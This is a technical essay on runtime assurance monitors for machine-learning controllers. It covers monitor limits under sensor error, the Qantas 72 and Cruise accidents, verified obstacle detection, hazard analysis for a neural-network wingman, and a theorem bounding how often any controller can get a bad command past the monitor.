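In *On Using Real-Time Reachability for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Controllers*, an earlier study of the one-tenth-scale cars, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues compared simulation with real hardware. They trained four controllers to steer around an empty track at 1 m/s. In simulation, they added six traffic cones and varied the speed. Twenty times a second, the monitor computed where the car could be during the next second if it kept its current steering command. If this region touched a cone or a wall, a backup controller that steers towards the largest gap took over.

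The cars collided in 93 of 1,440 simulated runs, or 6.5%. Of these, 53 happened at 1.5 m/s with the two controllers trained by imitation. Musau and colleagues explain that the simulator's friction differs from the real car's, so the monitor has to predict more than one second ahead. When they lengthened the prediction, these collisions disappeared.

But the design also relied on an unverified backup. Musau and colleagues acknowledge that the car can therefore enter a state from which every path ends in a collision. The proof covers only the algorithm that computes the reachable region, not the whole design.

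The real cars had no collisions in 80 runs. These runs were easier in some ways, since the track had no obstacles and the cars drove at no more than 1 m/s. The track was much narrower than the simulated one, so the monitor often predicted contact with a wall, and the learned controllers were in control only 9% to 26% of the time on average. The result therefore mostly reflects how well the backup drives. Even if the 80 runs were independent and equally risky, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true collision rate would be about 3.7%.

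The later study by Musau and colleagues added other moving cars, whose speed and direction the monitor treated as constant. It tested each combination of controller, speed and traffic in five simulated runs. A controller that follows a fixed path often crashed without runtime assurance but never with it. Even with runtime assurance, a controller that steers by camera crashed in four of five runs in the worst case, at 1.5 m/s among obstacles.

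Runtime assurance sometimes made a third controller, which steers towards gaps, crash more often. In one traffic setting at 0.5 m/s, this controller never crashed on its own, with or without obstacles, but crashed in every run with runtime assurance. The backup may explain this, because stopping is safe in front of a wall but not necessarily in traffic. The backup drives at no more than 0.3 m/s and stops if anything comes within half a metre, so the other cars, which drive at 0.5 m/s, could run into it.

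Musau and colleagues again eliminated all collisions by making the monitor look much further ahead. This also made the backup take over far more often, which they consider acceptable only in some applications.

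## What happens when the system's state is misjudged

Even with a correct plant model and a correct safe set, a monitor can only test the state that the sensors and their software estimate. Suppose the car is driving at 28.3 m/s and its sensor reports a wall 50 m away, but the wall is actually 45 m away. The monitor calculates that the car is on the boundary of the safe set, so the backup takes over and brakes at the full 8 m/s², but the car still hits the wall at about 9 m/s. If the sensor misses the wall, the monitor doesn't reject any command because of it, and the car hits the wall at full speed. The survey by Li and colleagues found that researchers seldom state the assumption that the estimate is correct.

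### Errors with a known limit

If engineers know how wrong a measurement can be, the monitor can consider every state that fits the measurements and admit only commands that are safe in all of them. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, which also treats the replacement of the learned controller, call these commands the common admissible set. If *C* contains all states that the measurements do not exclude, and *A*(*x*) contains the commands that are safe in state *x*, this set is

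*A*(*C*) = the intersection of *A*(*x*) over all *x* in *C*.

This is easy to apply to the car and the wall because the same state is worst for every command. If the distance sensor is accurate to 5 m and the speedometer to 0.5 m/s, a reading of 50 m means that the wall may be only 45 m away. The highest safe speed at that distance is 26.8 m/s, so the monitor has to switch to the backup when the speedometer shows 26.3 m/s.

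Choosing a safe command is harder if different states require different commands. Suppose a lorry has stopped in one of two lanes, and the car's sensors can't yet show which. Steering into either lane is safe only if the lorry is in the other, so neither steering command is in the common set, though braking may be. If no command from the learned controller is safe in every possible state, the set is empty and the backup has to take over. Engineers need to have proved separately that the backup is safe in this situation.

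More precise measurements make *C* smaller, which can only add commands to the common set. Better sensors therefore give the learned controller more freedom, but they don't make this design safer as long as *C* always contains the true state.

That condition is hard to guarantee if the error limits are statistical. Wan and colleagues warn that if each of thirteen state variables has its own 95% interval and the errors are independent, all the intervals contain the true values only 51% of the time. The risk also accumulates over time, so if a monitor runs ten times a second and *C* has a one-in-a-million chance of missing the true state at each step, the risk over an hour can reach 3.6%. Wan and colleagues recommend computing *C* so that a single probability covers the whole run.

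### Two states that look alike

At night, a clear road and a road with a dark obstacle on it may produce almost the same measurements. The command "keep going" is safe on the clear road and unsafe on the other. Wan and colleagues prove a limit on how well any monitor can handle such a pair of states:

*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1.

Here *α* is the probability that the monitor admits an unsafe command when the obstacle is there, and *β* is the probability that it refuses "keep going" when the road is clear. The distinguishability *δ* is the largest difference between the two states in the probability of any measurement event. It is 0 if the measurements have the same distribution in both states and 1 if the two distributions never overlap.

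The proof begins with the obstacle present, when the monitor admits "keep going" with probability at most *α*. Its decision depends only on the measurements and perhaps some random numbers, so this probability can be at most *δ* higher on the clear road. The monitor therefore admits the command there with probability at most *α* + *δ* and refuses it with probability at least 1 − *α* − *δ*.

If *δ* is 0.1 and the designer allows a false admission in 1% of cases, the monitor must refuse the good command at least 89% of the time. If the designer instead allows it to refuse the good command only 1% of the time, it may admit the unsafe one at least 89% of the time. Both rates can be as low as 1% only if *δ* is at least 0.98.

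A cleverer algorithm can't get round this limit, because the proof doesn't depend on how the monitor decides. More measurements can help, but slowly. For a sensor with independent, normally distributed noise, *δ* after *T* readings is at most

½ *r* √*T*,

where *r* is the difference between the two states' average readings, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If *r* is 0.1, *δ* can't reach 0.98 before the 385th reading. At ten readings a second, this takes 38.5 seconds, in which a car at 25 m/s covers almost a kilometre. If the average readings don't differ at all, *δ* stays at zero however long the monitor waits. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that control theorists already knew a version of this extreme case, and their theorem adds the cases in between.

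The theorem does not mean that a machine with imperfect sensors can't operate safely. Wan and colleagues list three ways out:

- Engineers can rule out the dangerous state in advance, for example by fencing off the road so that no obstacle can get onto it.
- The monitor can admit only commands that are safe in both states. The car could drive slowly enough to stop within the distance that its sensors can reliably check.
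- The monitor can hand control to the backup.

The fence has to work, and the other two options slow the system or interrupt its task. According to Wan and colleagues, these three are the only options if the monitor must allow for every state it can't exclude. A designer who deliberately accepts a small risk has other options.

### Qantas Flight 72

A wrong estimate can also cause an unnecessary intervention. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth. The A330 has flight-envelope protection, a form of runtime assurance in which flight computers can override the pilots to keep the aircraft out of dangerous states. One such state is a stall, in which the wings lose lift because their angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. When the measured angle gets too high, the computers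 push the nose down.

According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), one of the aircraft's three air data units began sending false values. These included brief spikes in the angle of attack, which the unit marked as valid. Two minutes later, the flight computers commanded the aircraft to pitch down.

The nose dropped to 8.4° below level. The captain immediately pulled back on his sidestick, but the ATSB found from the flight data recorder that the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. Almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt hit the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. The computers commanded a second, weaker pitch-down less than three minutes later, and the crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia.

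The designers had planned for a faulty unit. The flight computers compared all three angles, and if one of the two they normally averaged differed too much from the others, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. But if a second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could use the false value. *AF447*, a post on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, quotes a passage from the investigation saying that the manufacturer's simulations reproduced this. The aircraft was flying normally, but the computers responded as designed for one close to a stall and moved the elevators by 10°. Of this, 4° came from the protection against a high angle of attack and 6° from a related function that counters pitching up.

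The ATSB found that the other two units worked correctly throughout. The captain's display also showed false readings, but he noticed them fluctuating and used the first officer's display and the standby instruments instead. The captain, who was the primary controller here, had therefore recognised the bad data before the computers acted on it and overrode him.

This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Reviews, tests and simulations during development had all missed the flaw. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm so that false data from any single unit can't affect it, according to the ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011).

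In a driverless car, a false reading can be more dangerous if the learned controller and the monitor share a sensor. If that sensor misses a wall, the controller drives at the wall and the monitor doesn't intervene. Suppose any one sensor misses one obstacle in a thousand. With a shared sensor, the controller and the monitor both miss one obstacle in a thousand, but with separate sensors that fail independently, both miss the same obstacle only once in a million. Separate sensors can still fail together if fog blinds both, so adding a second sensor of the same type may achieve little.

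### A verified obstacle detector

Many driverless cars detect obstacles with neural networks, which nobody can verify for every scene. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three, the car's automation failed to detect a lorry, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her.

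Their design adds a second detector that engineers can analyse mathematically. It uses lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. The detector follows the laser points outwards from the car along the ground. Where the slope between neighbouring points changes by more than 10°, it counts the point as part of an obstacle. It doesn't need to identify the obstacle, because avoiding a collision only requires the obstacle's distance and the line that the car must not cross. If this detector finds an obstacle that the neural network missed and the car might hit it, the monitor applies the brakes.

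Bansal and colleagues prove that the detector finds every obstacle that meets certain conditions, and that the car can stop in time. The guarantee requires that:

- the obstacle is tall enough for its distance, and wide enough for a beam to hit it, which means 17 cm at 75 m for the lidar on Waymo's cars;
- its surface returns the laser light, which very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces may not do;
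- at least one beam hits the ground in front of it;
- it is stationary or moving away;
- the car stays below a speed limit.

The speed limit comes from the same stopping condition used for brakes with a delay, where the delay is now the longest computing time. In the researchers' simulation, the car braked at 7.5 m/s², the delay was 0.01 seconds and the obstacle was the back of a saloon car, 0.75 m high. The resulting limit was 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h, which implies that the car had only 21 m in which to stop. The lidar had a range of 100 m, but beyond that stopping distance the gaps between its beams are too large to guarantee that the detector finds an obstacle of this height.

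Weather can reduce the limit further. Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb is that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. With a range of 10 m, the limit falls to about 12 m/s. With a range of 1 m, the guarantee doesn't hold at any speed, because the detector needs a point on the ground to start from and the simulated lidar's lowest beam meets the ground 3.9 m away.

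Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes that Waymo recorded on real roads. Of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, an automatic comparison flagged 163 as possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the detector had found but split into two parts. They concluded that the detector had missed no obstacles. This is good evidence for clear weather, but weaker than 7,565 separate obstacles would provide, because the same vehicles appear in many consecutive frames.

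In simulated drives, a stationary vehicle was hidden from the neural network. At starting speeds below the limit, the car crashed only where it would also have crashed if it had braked from the first moment. At higher starting speeds, it crashed more often than it would have with immediate braking.

The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground. The full detector also filters out noise and groups points into objects, and Bansal and colleagues leave the verification of these steps to future work. The monitor also doesn't check how the learned controller responds to an obstacle that both detectors have found. If a deer jumps into the road and the neural network fails to detect it, the monitor brakes. The monitor can't determine whether swerving or braking would cause a worse crash with another vehicle, so it returns control once the network detects the deer, even if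 the car then hits it.

### When the monitor uses learned outputs

Perception Simplex often brakes for obstacles that are not in the car's way, because its monitor has no information about lanes. *Synergistic Simplex* lets the monitor use the lanes a neural network detects. The monitor brakes for an unnoticed obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores those further away.

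Using a learned output in the monitor gives faults a new way to reach the monitor. The paper therefore allows only outputs from functions that neither feed into the learned obstacle detector nor depend on it. If the monitor used the output of a learned program that prepares images for the obstacle detector, a single fault in that program could make both the monitor and the detector miss the same obstacle. The lane detector qualifies because the obstacle detector doesn't use its output. As long as the detected lanes are correct, the monitor still protects the car against missed obstacles.

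If the lanes are wrong as well, the car is less safe than with Perception Simplex. Let *f*₁ be the probability that wrong lanes directly cause a dangerous command, *f*₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does so when the monitor fails to correct it, and *f*₃ the probability that wrong lanes mislead the monitor. When both detectors fail, the probability of a dangerous command is

*f*₁ with Perception Simplex, and *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃(1 − *f*₁) with Synergistic Simplex.

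The size of the added risk depends on the values of *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃, though the paper describes it as marginal. If *f*₁ is 0.2, *f*₂ is 0.9 and *f*₃ is 0.5, the probability rises from 20% to 56%. Without any monitor it would be 92%.

The rate at which both functions fail together therefore matters, but the paper's definition of independence doesn't limit it. The definition requires only that neither function use the other's output. In the driving system the researchers tested, one neural network detects both lanes and obstacles from the same cameras and lidar, so glare or an unusual road could cause errors in both at once. The tests excluded this by assuming correct lane data and working sensors.

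When the researchers placed a hidden obstacle in a neighbouring lane, the car finished its route in 7 of 10 simulated runs with Synergistic Simplex and in 1 of 10 with Perception Simplex. There were no collisions with either design or with the neural network alone, since the obstacle wasn't in the car's way. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed in all 10 runs with the network alone, while both monitors stopped it every time. The experiments support the claim that lane information reduces unnecessary braking, but they don't test how the monitor performs when that information is wrong.

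### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

For some tasks, such as finding a runway in a camera image, engineers have no verified alternative to a neural network, so a monitor can only look for signs that the network may be wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) measures how well three such monitors work on a network that locates runways during landing.

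One monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the range the system was designed for. Another compares the image's brightness, saturation and two other simple properties with those of the training images. The third checks whether the network's internal values resemble those from correct detections in training. The table below gives the results on 2,212 synthetic test images of runways the network had not seen before. The first three columns of figures are percentages of all images, and the last is calculated from them.

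| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the network's errors, but they also rejected so many correct results that the error rate among the accepted images barely fell. They accepted 52% of the wrong results and rejected 39% of the correct ones, so the sum in the inequality for two similar states is 0.91. That sum would be 1 for a monitor that rejected images at random and 0 for a perfect one.

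The test was strict, since it counted a detected runway as wrong unless its outline overlapped closely enough with the true one. Dario and colleagues also chose simple monitors to illustrate the three types, so better ones may exist. They conclude that monitors that reject this many correct results are not good enough for safety-critical systems.

The results for damaged images depended on the type of damage. With medium or strong random noise, the monitor of image properties rejected every image, so it missed no errors but left the aircraft without a runway position. With medium frosted-glass blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of the images, and the monitors of image properties and internal values together missed 71% of these errors. The monitor of internal values did worst under the strongest noise, where it missed 94% of the errors, probably because the noise also disturbed the values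 it checked.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) report a much better result for another monitor that looks inside a network. They broke down the network's internal values into 512 components, many of which respond to recognisable things such as runway edges and markings. Their monitor checks which of 34 selected components are active. Given one image with a runway and one without, it gave the image with the runway the higher score 96% of the time.

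This is easier than finding the network's errors. The researchers made the images without a runway by cropping it out, so the monitor only had to detect that the runway was missing. On an approach, the aircraft could also be in danger if the network finds the runway but places its corners slightly wrong. Valentin and colleagues note that an error of more than two pixels can put the aircraft's estimated position off by hundreds of metres. Their network's average error on test images was 4.4 pixels, and they did not test whether the monitor detects misplaced corners.

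## What the envelope fails to describe

Even with a correct plant model and perfect sensors, a monitor enforces only the rules that someone has written down. These rules define the constraint set, and the envelope consists of that set and the safe set computed from it. A hazard is any condition of the real system that can lead to a loss, whether or not the envelope describes it. The safety theorem is about the envelope, so it guarantees protection only from the hazards that the envelope describes.

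The envelope of the car that drives at a wall consists of a single rule about distance and speed. It can fall short in three ways:

- Nobody listed the hazard. A child may run into the road in front of the wall, but the rule mentions only the wall.
- Engineers listed the hazard but can't express it as a limit on the modelled state. They may know that hot brakes grip less, but no limit on distance and speed can keep the brakes cool unless the model includes their temperature.
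- The backup's own action does harm. Full braking keeps the car away from the wall, but a lorry close behind may run into it.

### A neural network as wingman

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues looked for such gaps before anyone had built the system. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, analysed a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a lead aircraft flown by a pilot. The wingman is a modified F-16 or Learjet that stands in for an unmanned aircraft. Three mechanisms guard against the network's mistakes:

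- A safety filter keeps the wingman at a minimum distance from the lead and inside a geofence, which is the boundary of the permitted airspace.
- A flight-limit monitor checks values such as speed, angle of attack and load factor. If one leaves its permitted range, the monitor hands control to a safety pilot on board.
- The safety pilot backs up the filter, watches for everything else and can take over at any time.

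The method starts from losses instead of broken parts. The analysts first list the accidents that the people involved would find unacceptable, then the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of what controls what, including people. For each signal in the diagram, they ask whether it could be dangerous to send it in the wrong situation, not send it, send it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or too late. Every "yes" is an unsafe control action, and the analysts look for its causes and write requirements for it.

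The five accidents are death or injury, damage to property on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and failure to achieve the mission's goals. Mission failure also affects safety, because the pilots would have to repeat a failed test and face its risks again. The analysts then listed six hazards, which the design deals with in different ways.

| Hazard | What guards against it |
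|---|---|
| The aircraft gets too close to another aircraft or the terrain | The filter for the lead aircraft, the safety pilot for other traffic, and a planned minimum altitude for terrain |
| The aircraft loses control | The flight-limit monitor, and the safety pilot for jet wash |
| The aircraft leaves the permitted airspace | The filter |
| The aircraft manoeuvres so hard that it harms the pilot or itself | The flight-limit monitor and the safety pilot |
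| The aircraft fails to keep its test data | No automatic protection, only an alert to the crew |
| The aircraft does not carry out the planned operations | No automatic protection |

The filter is the part with a safety theorem, but the only hazard it fully covers is a geofence violation. It covers collisions only with the lead aircraft. The mechanisms can also cause the last hazard, an early end to the test, because the test stops whenever the flight-limit monitor hands over control.

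The safety pilot appears in three of the six rows. On an unmanned aircraft, nobody would be on board to watch for other traffic, and the flight-limit monitor would have no one to hand control to. Engineers would have to find another way to do each of the pilot's jobs before applying the result of this analysis to such an aircraft.

### Jet wash and line of sight

The lead aircraft's engines leave a trail of disturbed air called jet wash. A wingman that crosses it quickly may be fine, but one that lingers can suffer excessive wear or lose control. In some circumstances, the safety pilot can safely lose sight of the lead for a few seconds, but not for long. In both cases the risk grows with time, but the filter's rules limit only the state at a single moment.

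Hobbs and colleagues therefore introduced what they call soft safety constraints, which are desirable but not strictly enforced:

- Within 500 feet of the lead, the wingman's nose should be at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail.
- Within 500 feet, the wingman should fly no higher than the lead, so that the safety pilot can see it.
- Between 100 and 300 feet, it should avoid abrupt manoeuvres and approach at less than 10 feet per second.
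- It should stay 50 feet away from the path the lead has flown in the last 60 seconds.

The jet-wash rule depends on the lead's past positions as well as its current one. At 250 knots, the lead's path over the last 60 seconds is 7.7 km long. A filter that enforced the rule would have to store this path and add it to the modelled state.

Engineers could also add a time limit. "Never stay in jet wash for more than five seconds" is a safety property, and a monitor with a suitable backup could enforce it in the same way as a deadline. But someone would first have to find out how many seconds are safe and where the disturbed air drifts in the wind. Hobbs and colleagues call their own rule an oversimplification. The obstacle seems to be a lack of knowledge about jet wash more than the logic.

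The design protects against jet wash in two ways. The neural network is penalised during training for breaking the soft constraints, and the safety pilot watches for violations during the flight. The first protection depends on a controller that nobody has verified. The filter could also steer the aircraft into jet wash while avoiding a collision. One requirement therefore places jet wash outside the filter's scope, and another is that the safety pilot must know this.

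### When the monitor must not act

Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, performs a 5 g pull-up that is harmful in some situations, and its designers wrote the requirements to account for those situations. The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues lists twenty of these requirements in generalised form. Eleven come under "do no harm", six under "do not interfere" and three under "prevent collisions", the lowest of the three priorities.

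One requirement forbids the manoeuvre when the aircraft is too slow. At a given angle of attack, lift grows with the square of the speed, and a 5 g pull-up needs five times the lift of level flight. The aircraft must therefore fly at least √5 (about 2.24) times its level-flight stalling speed. If that speed is 120 knots, the aircraft can't pull 5 g below 268 knots. Another requirement forbids a pull-up when the angle of attack is already excessive, because this could also make the aircraft stall.

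Other requirements deal with the pilot, who must be able to interrupt a recovery, start one manually, and choose between two levels of protection. The lower level uses smaller safety buffers so that the system doesn't keep interrupting deliberate low flying. If the aircraft is too slow for a recovery, the system must alert the pilot that the protection is gone.

Ranking collision prevention last makes sense even in a collision avoidance system, because most of the time an F-16 is not about to hit the ground, and a needless 5 g manoeuvre would endanger a healthy aircraft. The tutorial also describes the ranking as critical to the system's acceptance, and the system can't save pilots who switch it off. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) reports that Auto GCAS had saved 13 pilots in 12 F-16s. This is strong evidence that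 a system with deliberate gaps can be worth having, though it doesn't measure how many pilots died while one of the exceptions applied.

A monitor should intervene more readily when the intervention can do less harm. The tutorial compares Auto GCAS with lift doors. Doors that reopen without reason delay passengers by only a few seconds, so the designer can accept many false alarms to miss almost nobody in the doorway. But even this usually harmless action needs an exception, because the doors must not open while the lift is moving.

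### The Cruise accident

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman on a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, according to the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission. The taxi also hit her and stopped, then started moving again with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

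*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from this report and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. The table gives times relative to the moment the taxi hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The woman steps onto the crossing ahead of the taxi, which is accelerating at about 9 km/h |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her in the neighbouring lane |
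| −0.8 s | She enters the taxi's lane, 6.6 m ahead of it |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h, and its software takes this for a side impact |
| 1.78 s | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over |
| 3.8 s | A front wheel spins because the woman's body is holding the car back |
| 5.8 s | The software reacts to the wheel slip and begins to slow the car |
| 8.8 s | The taxi stops for good |

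The taxi pulled over because its designers wanted it to reach a "minimal risk condition" after a collision. Koopman explains that, despite the name, this is a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash but need not minimise it. The public documents don't describe the taxi as a Simplex design, but pulling over served the same purpose as a backup controller's manoeuvre. Pulling over would probably have been right after a light knock to the side of the car.

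Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reported Exponent's finding that the software was wrong about the woman's location, which part of the car had hit her and the car's own position. The car's body blocked much of the lidar's view of her. A camera on the left side showed her legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but never classified them as part of a person. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so a search for broken components would not have revealed the problem.

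Better perception might have prevented the dragging, but a more cautious fallback would have prevented it even if perception had been no better. The taxi had braked because its software treated something in its lane as a possible person. It could have followed the rule "after hitting something that may be a person, stay still until someone has checked". Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed permission from Cruise's remote staff before moving. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

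Cruise chose a remedy of this kind. According to *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), which closed an investigation by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the company recalled the software of 950 vehicles in November 2023 because a car might pull over after a collision "instead of remaining stationary". Cruise said that with the new software, the taxi would have stayed where it was.

Staying put can also be harmful, for example on a level crossing or in front of a fire engine, and cars that wait for remote staff can block a city's streets. The designer therefore has to weigh the harm of staying against the harm of moving. If dragging a person is 1,000 times as bad as standing in a traffic lane, pulling over is better only when the chance that someone is under the car is below 1 in 1,000. Software can hardly establish that just after the car has hit an unidentified object.

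A general check on the car's motion ended the dragging. The software detected that the wheels were slipping and slowed the car, without recognising that a person was underneath. Koopman reports that the taxi might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. This kind of check resembles ModelPlex's model monitor, which compares the plant's motion with what the model allows, and it can catch hazards that nobody listed. But it reacts only after something has gone wrong. In this case, the woman was under a moving car for seven seconds after its first stop.

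### Rules that conflict

A filter can also fail because its rules contradict each other. Suppose the car is 40 m from the wall at 25 m/s, and a lorry is following 10 m behind at the same speed. The car can brake at 8 m/s², but the lorry at only 5 m/s². The filter's two rules are that the car must not hit the wall and that it must not brake so hard that the lorry hits it.

To stop before the wall, the car must brake at no less than 25²/(2 × 40), or 7.8 m/s². The lorry needs 62.5 m to stop even if it starts braking at the same moment. With a gap of 10 m, the car must therefore take at least 52.5 m to stop, so it can brake at no more than 6.0 m/s². No command satisfies both rules, although the car could obey either one alone.

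The state is in the safe set for the wall and in the safe set for the lorry, and a collision is still unavoidable. Engineers therefore can't compute a safe set for each rule separately and use the overlap. They have to compute one set for all the rules together. If the lorry always keeps its distance of 10 m until the braking starts, the car also has to satisfy

*v*² ≤ 10(*d* + 10),

which lowers its highest safe speed at 40 m from 25.3 to 22.4 m/s.

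The wingman's filter has the same problem, since it must both avoid the lead aircraft and stay inside the geofence. If the lead flies close to the boundary, the only way to avoid it may be to leave the permitted airspace. The flight test would sensibly try the two functions separately before combining them. If the filter finds no safe command, it must alert the safety pilot.

Even a jointly computed set doesn't help if the car can't control the situation. The lorry's driver may close the gap to 2 m at any time, so the designer has to decide in advance which rule the car should break if that happens. Hitting the lorry at a small difference in speed is probably better than hitting the wall, but the envelope treats both simply as violations. Hobbs and colleagues point out that returning to the safe set is not always the best response once a plant has left it. They cite a method for free-flying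 spacecraft that instead minimises the damage from an inevitable collision.

### Machines that cannot stop

The car's backup can end in a standstill, but an aeroplane or a spacecraft can't stop in this way, so the tutorial suggests safe repeating paths instead. An aeroplane can fly in circles, and a spacecraft near a satellite can coast around it on an ellipse without using its engines. The ellipse is twice as long as it is wide, so a spacecraft that must stay 100 m away needs one at least 200 m wide and 400 m long.

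Such a path is safe forever only if the spacecraft follows it exactly. If its speed along the satellite's direction of travel is off by 1 cm/s, then by the standard equations for this motion the whole ellipse drifts at 3 cm/s, or 162 m per 90-minute orbit. The spacecraft can soon come within 100 m of the satellite. The tutorial therefore recommends a backup controller that keeps steering the machine back to the safe path. This uses fuel, and an aeroplane uses fuel even to fly in circles. The guarantee of safety "for all future time" therefore lasts at most until the fuel runs out, unless the backup can also land the aeroplane.

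Sometimes no action is known to be safe. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, gives the example of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its airspeed measurements became unreliable. Rushby holds that there was then "no truly safe way to fly". Pilots learn to hold the aircraft's pitch and thrust steady in such a case, but the automation disengaged and handed control to them.

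Rushby thinks automation should do at least what the pilots' instructions say and keep flying as well as it can. But designers might use a mode for hopeless situations as an excuse for not handling difficult cases properly, and the software might activate it by mistake on a healthy aircraft.

### How far hazard analysis closes the gap

The wingman analysis partly supports the view that all these gaps are failures of preparation, which a thorough hazard analysis would find before the machine goes into service. Its tables contain 69 unsafe control actions and 86 requirements. Of these, 42 actions and 42 requirements concern messages from the lead aircraft, and the rest concern signals inside the wingman.

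Some of the findings concern the premises of the safety theorem. For example, if the crew changes the geofence during the flight or switches the filter off and on again, the aircraft may already be in violation when the filter starts, so the analysts require a check of the starting state. They also found that the filter might send a speed in feet per second to a component that expects knots. A proof about the filter's mathematics would not reveal either problem. The analysis also improved the system by showing that the design needed more feedback signals.

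The tables, which Hobbs and colleagues call work in progress, cover only 7 of the 17 signals inside the wingman and 1 of the 9 connections between the aircraft and the ground station. Many requirements end with an instruction to follow a contingency plan that has not yet been written. Ten of them also contain what looks like a copying error. As written, they would require a lead aircraft with a faulty fuel reading to report that its rate of rotation is invalid.

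With more work, analysts could fix all of this by asking the method's four questions about every signal in the diagram. They would still miss the display and controls through which the crew operates the system, and the agencies that manage the airspace, which Hobbs and colleagues left out to keep the analysis manageable. Their answers about the signals in the diagram could also be incomplete, because a command can be dangerous in a situation that nobody thinks of.

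Proving that the list of hazards is complete would require a description of everything that can happen to the real aircraft, and a proof that this description leaves nothing out. The claim that every hazard has been listed is therefore like a safety property, because a single accident can refute it but no finite record can prove it.

The flight test's designers rely on people to handle conditions they did not foresee. They assume in their analysis that the pilots or the ground crew will notice such conditions, and the pilots are then to take control and end the test. This is reasonable for a short test in daylight and good weather with a safety pilot on board, but much harder to justify for a driverless taxi at night.

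Experience in service helps, but it provides the least evidence about the rarest situations. NHTSA's investigation of Cruise covered 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, only five of which involved a collision. The company had far more data on how its cars avoided pedestrians than on what they did after hitting one. According to Koopman, Cruise staff used the words "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" when they discussed whether the software could have tracked the woman through the first impact. Exponent, however, thought at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved.

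Rushby proposes that companies and regulators turn the existing rules for safe flying and driving into monitors, and update them after every incident, to draw on more experience than any one company has. He believes such monitors would have prevented three fatal crashes in which a car's automation failed to respond to what was in its path.

The Cruise accident gives some support to this idea. California's traffic code requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian on a crossing. In the 2.6 seconds the woman spent crossing the taxi's lane, before the Nissan hit her, the taxi more than doubled its speed because its software predicted she would be out of the way in time. A monitor enforcing the legal rule would have slowed the taxi and might have left it enough room to stop.

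Rules for human drivers leave out much that people do without being told. Exponent wrote that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Engineers have to turn this common sense into explicit rules, and each new rule can conflict with the others or trigger a needless intervention. Rushby warns that such false alarms are dangerous as well as annoying.

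## Whether safety becomes independent of the learned controller

The safety proof doesn't depend on how the primary controller works. If the proof's premises hold, engineers can retrain a learned controller every week or replace it with another company's without repeating the safety work, and even an attacker's controller could not take the plant out of the safe set.

According to Wan and colleagues, this promise of independence is why runtime assurance is attractive for learned components, which developers update too often to recertify the whole system each time. But they know of no earlier work that states precisely when the promise holds, and they show that it fails for a widely used type of monitor.

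### A theorem about replacing the controller

Wan and colleagues consider a monitor that computes a set of admissible commands at each step. If the learned controller's proposed command is in this set, the plant carries it out. Otherwise the backup takes over. The theorem assumes almost nothing about the controller, which may have access to the plant's true state, all the sensor noise so far and the admissible set, and may output the most harmful command available.

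A command is bad if the backup might be unable to keep the plant safe after it. The worst possible controller will choose a bad command whenever the admitted set contains one, and no controller can get one through otherwise. The highest probability with which any controller can get a bad command through in a given step therefore equals the probability that the admitted set contains one.

For a run of *T* steps, Wan and colleagues prove that the probability of breaking a safety rule is at most

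Γ + (*ε*₁ + *ε*₂ + … + *ε*_T) + *η*,

whichever controller proposes the commands, and even if someone swaps it in the middle of the run. The terms describe the rest of the design:

- Γ is the probability that the monitor's region of possible states misses the true state at any time during the run.
- *ε*_t is the probability that, at step *t*, the monitor admits a command that isn't safe in every state of that region.
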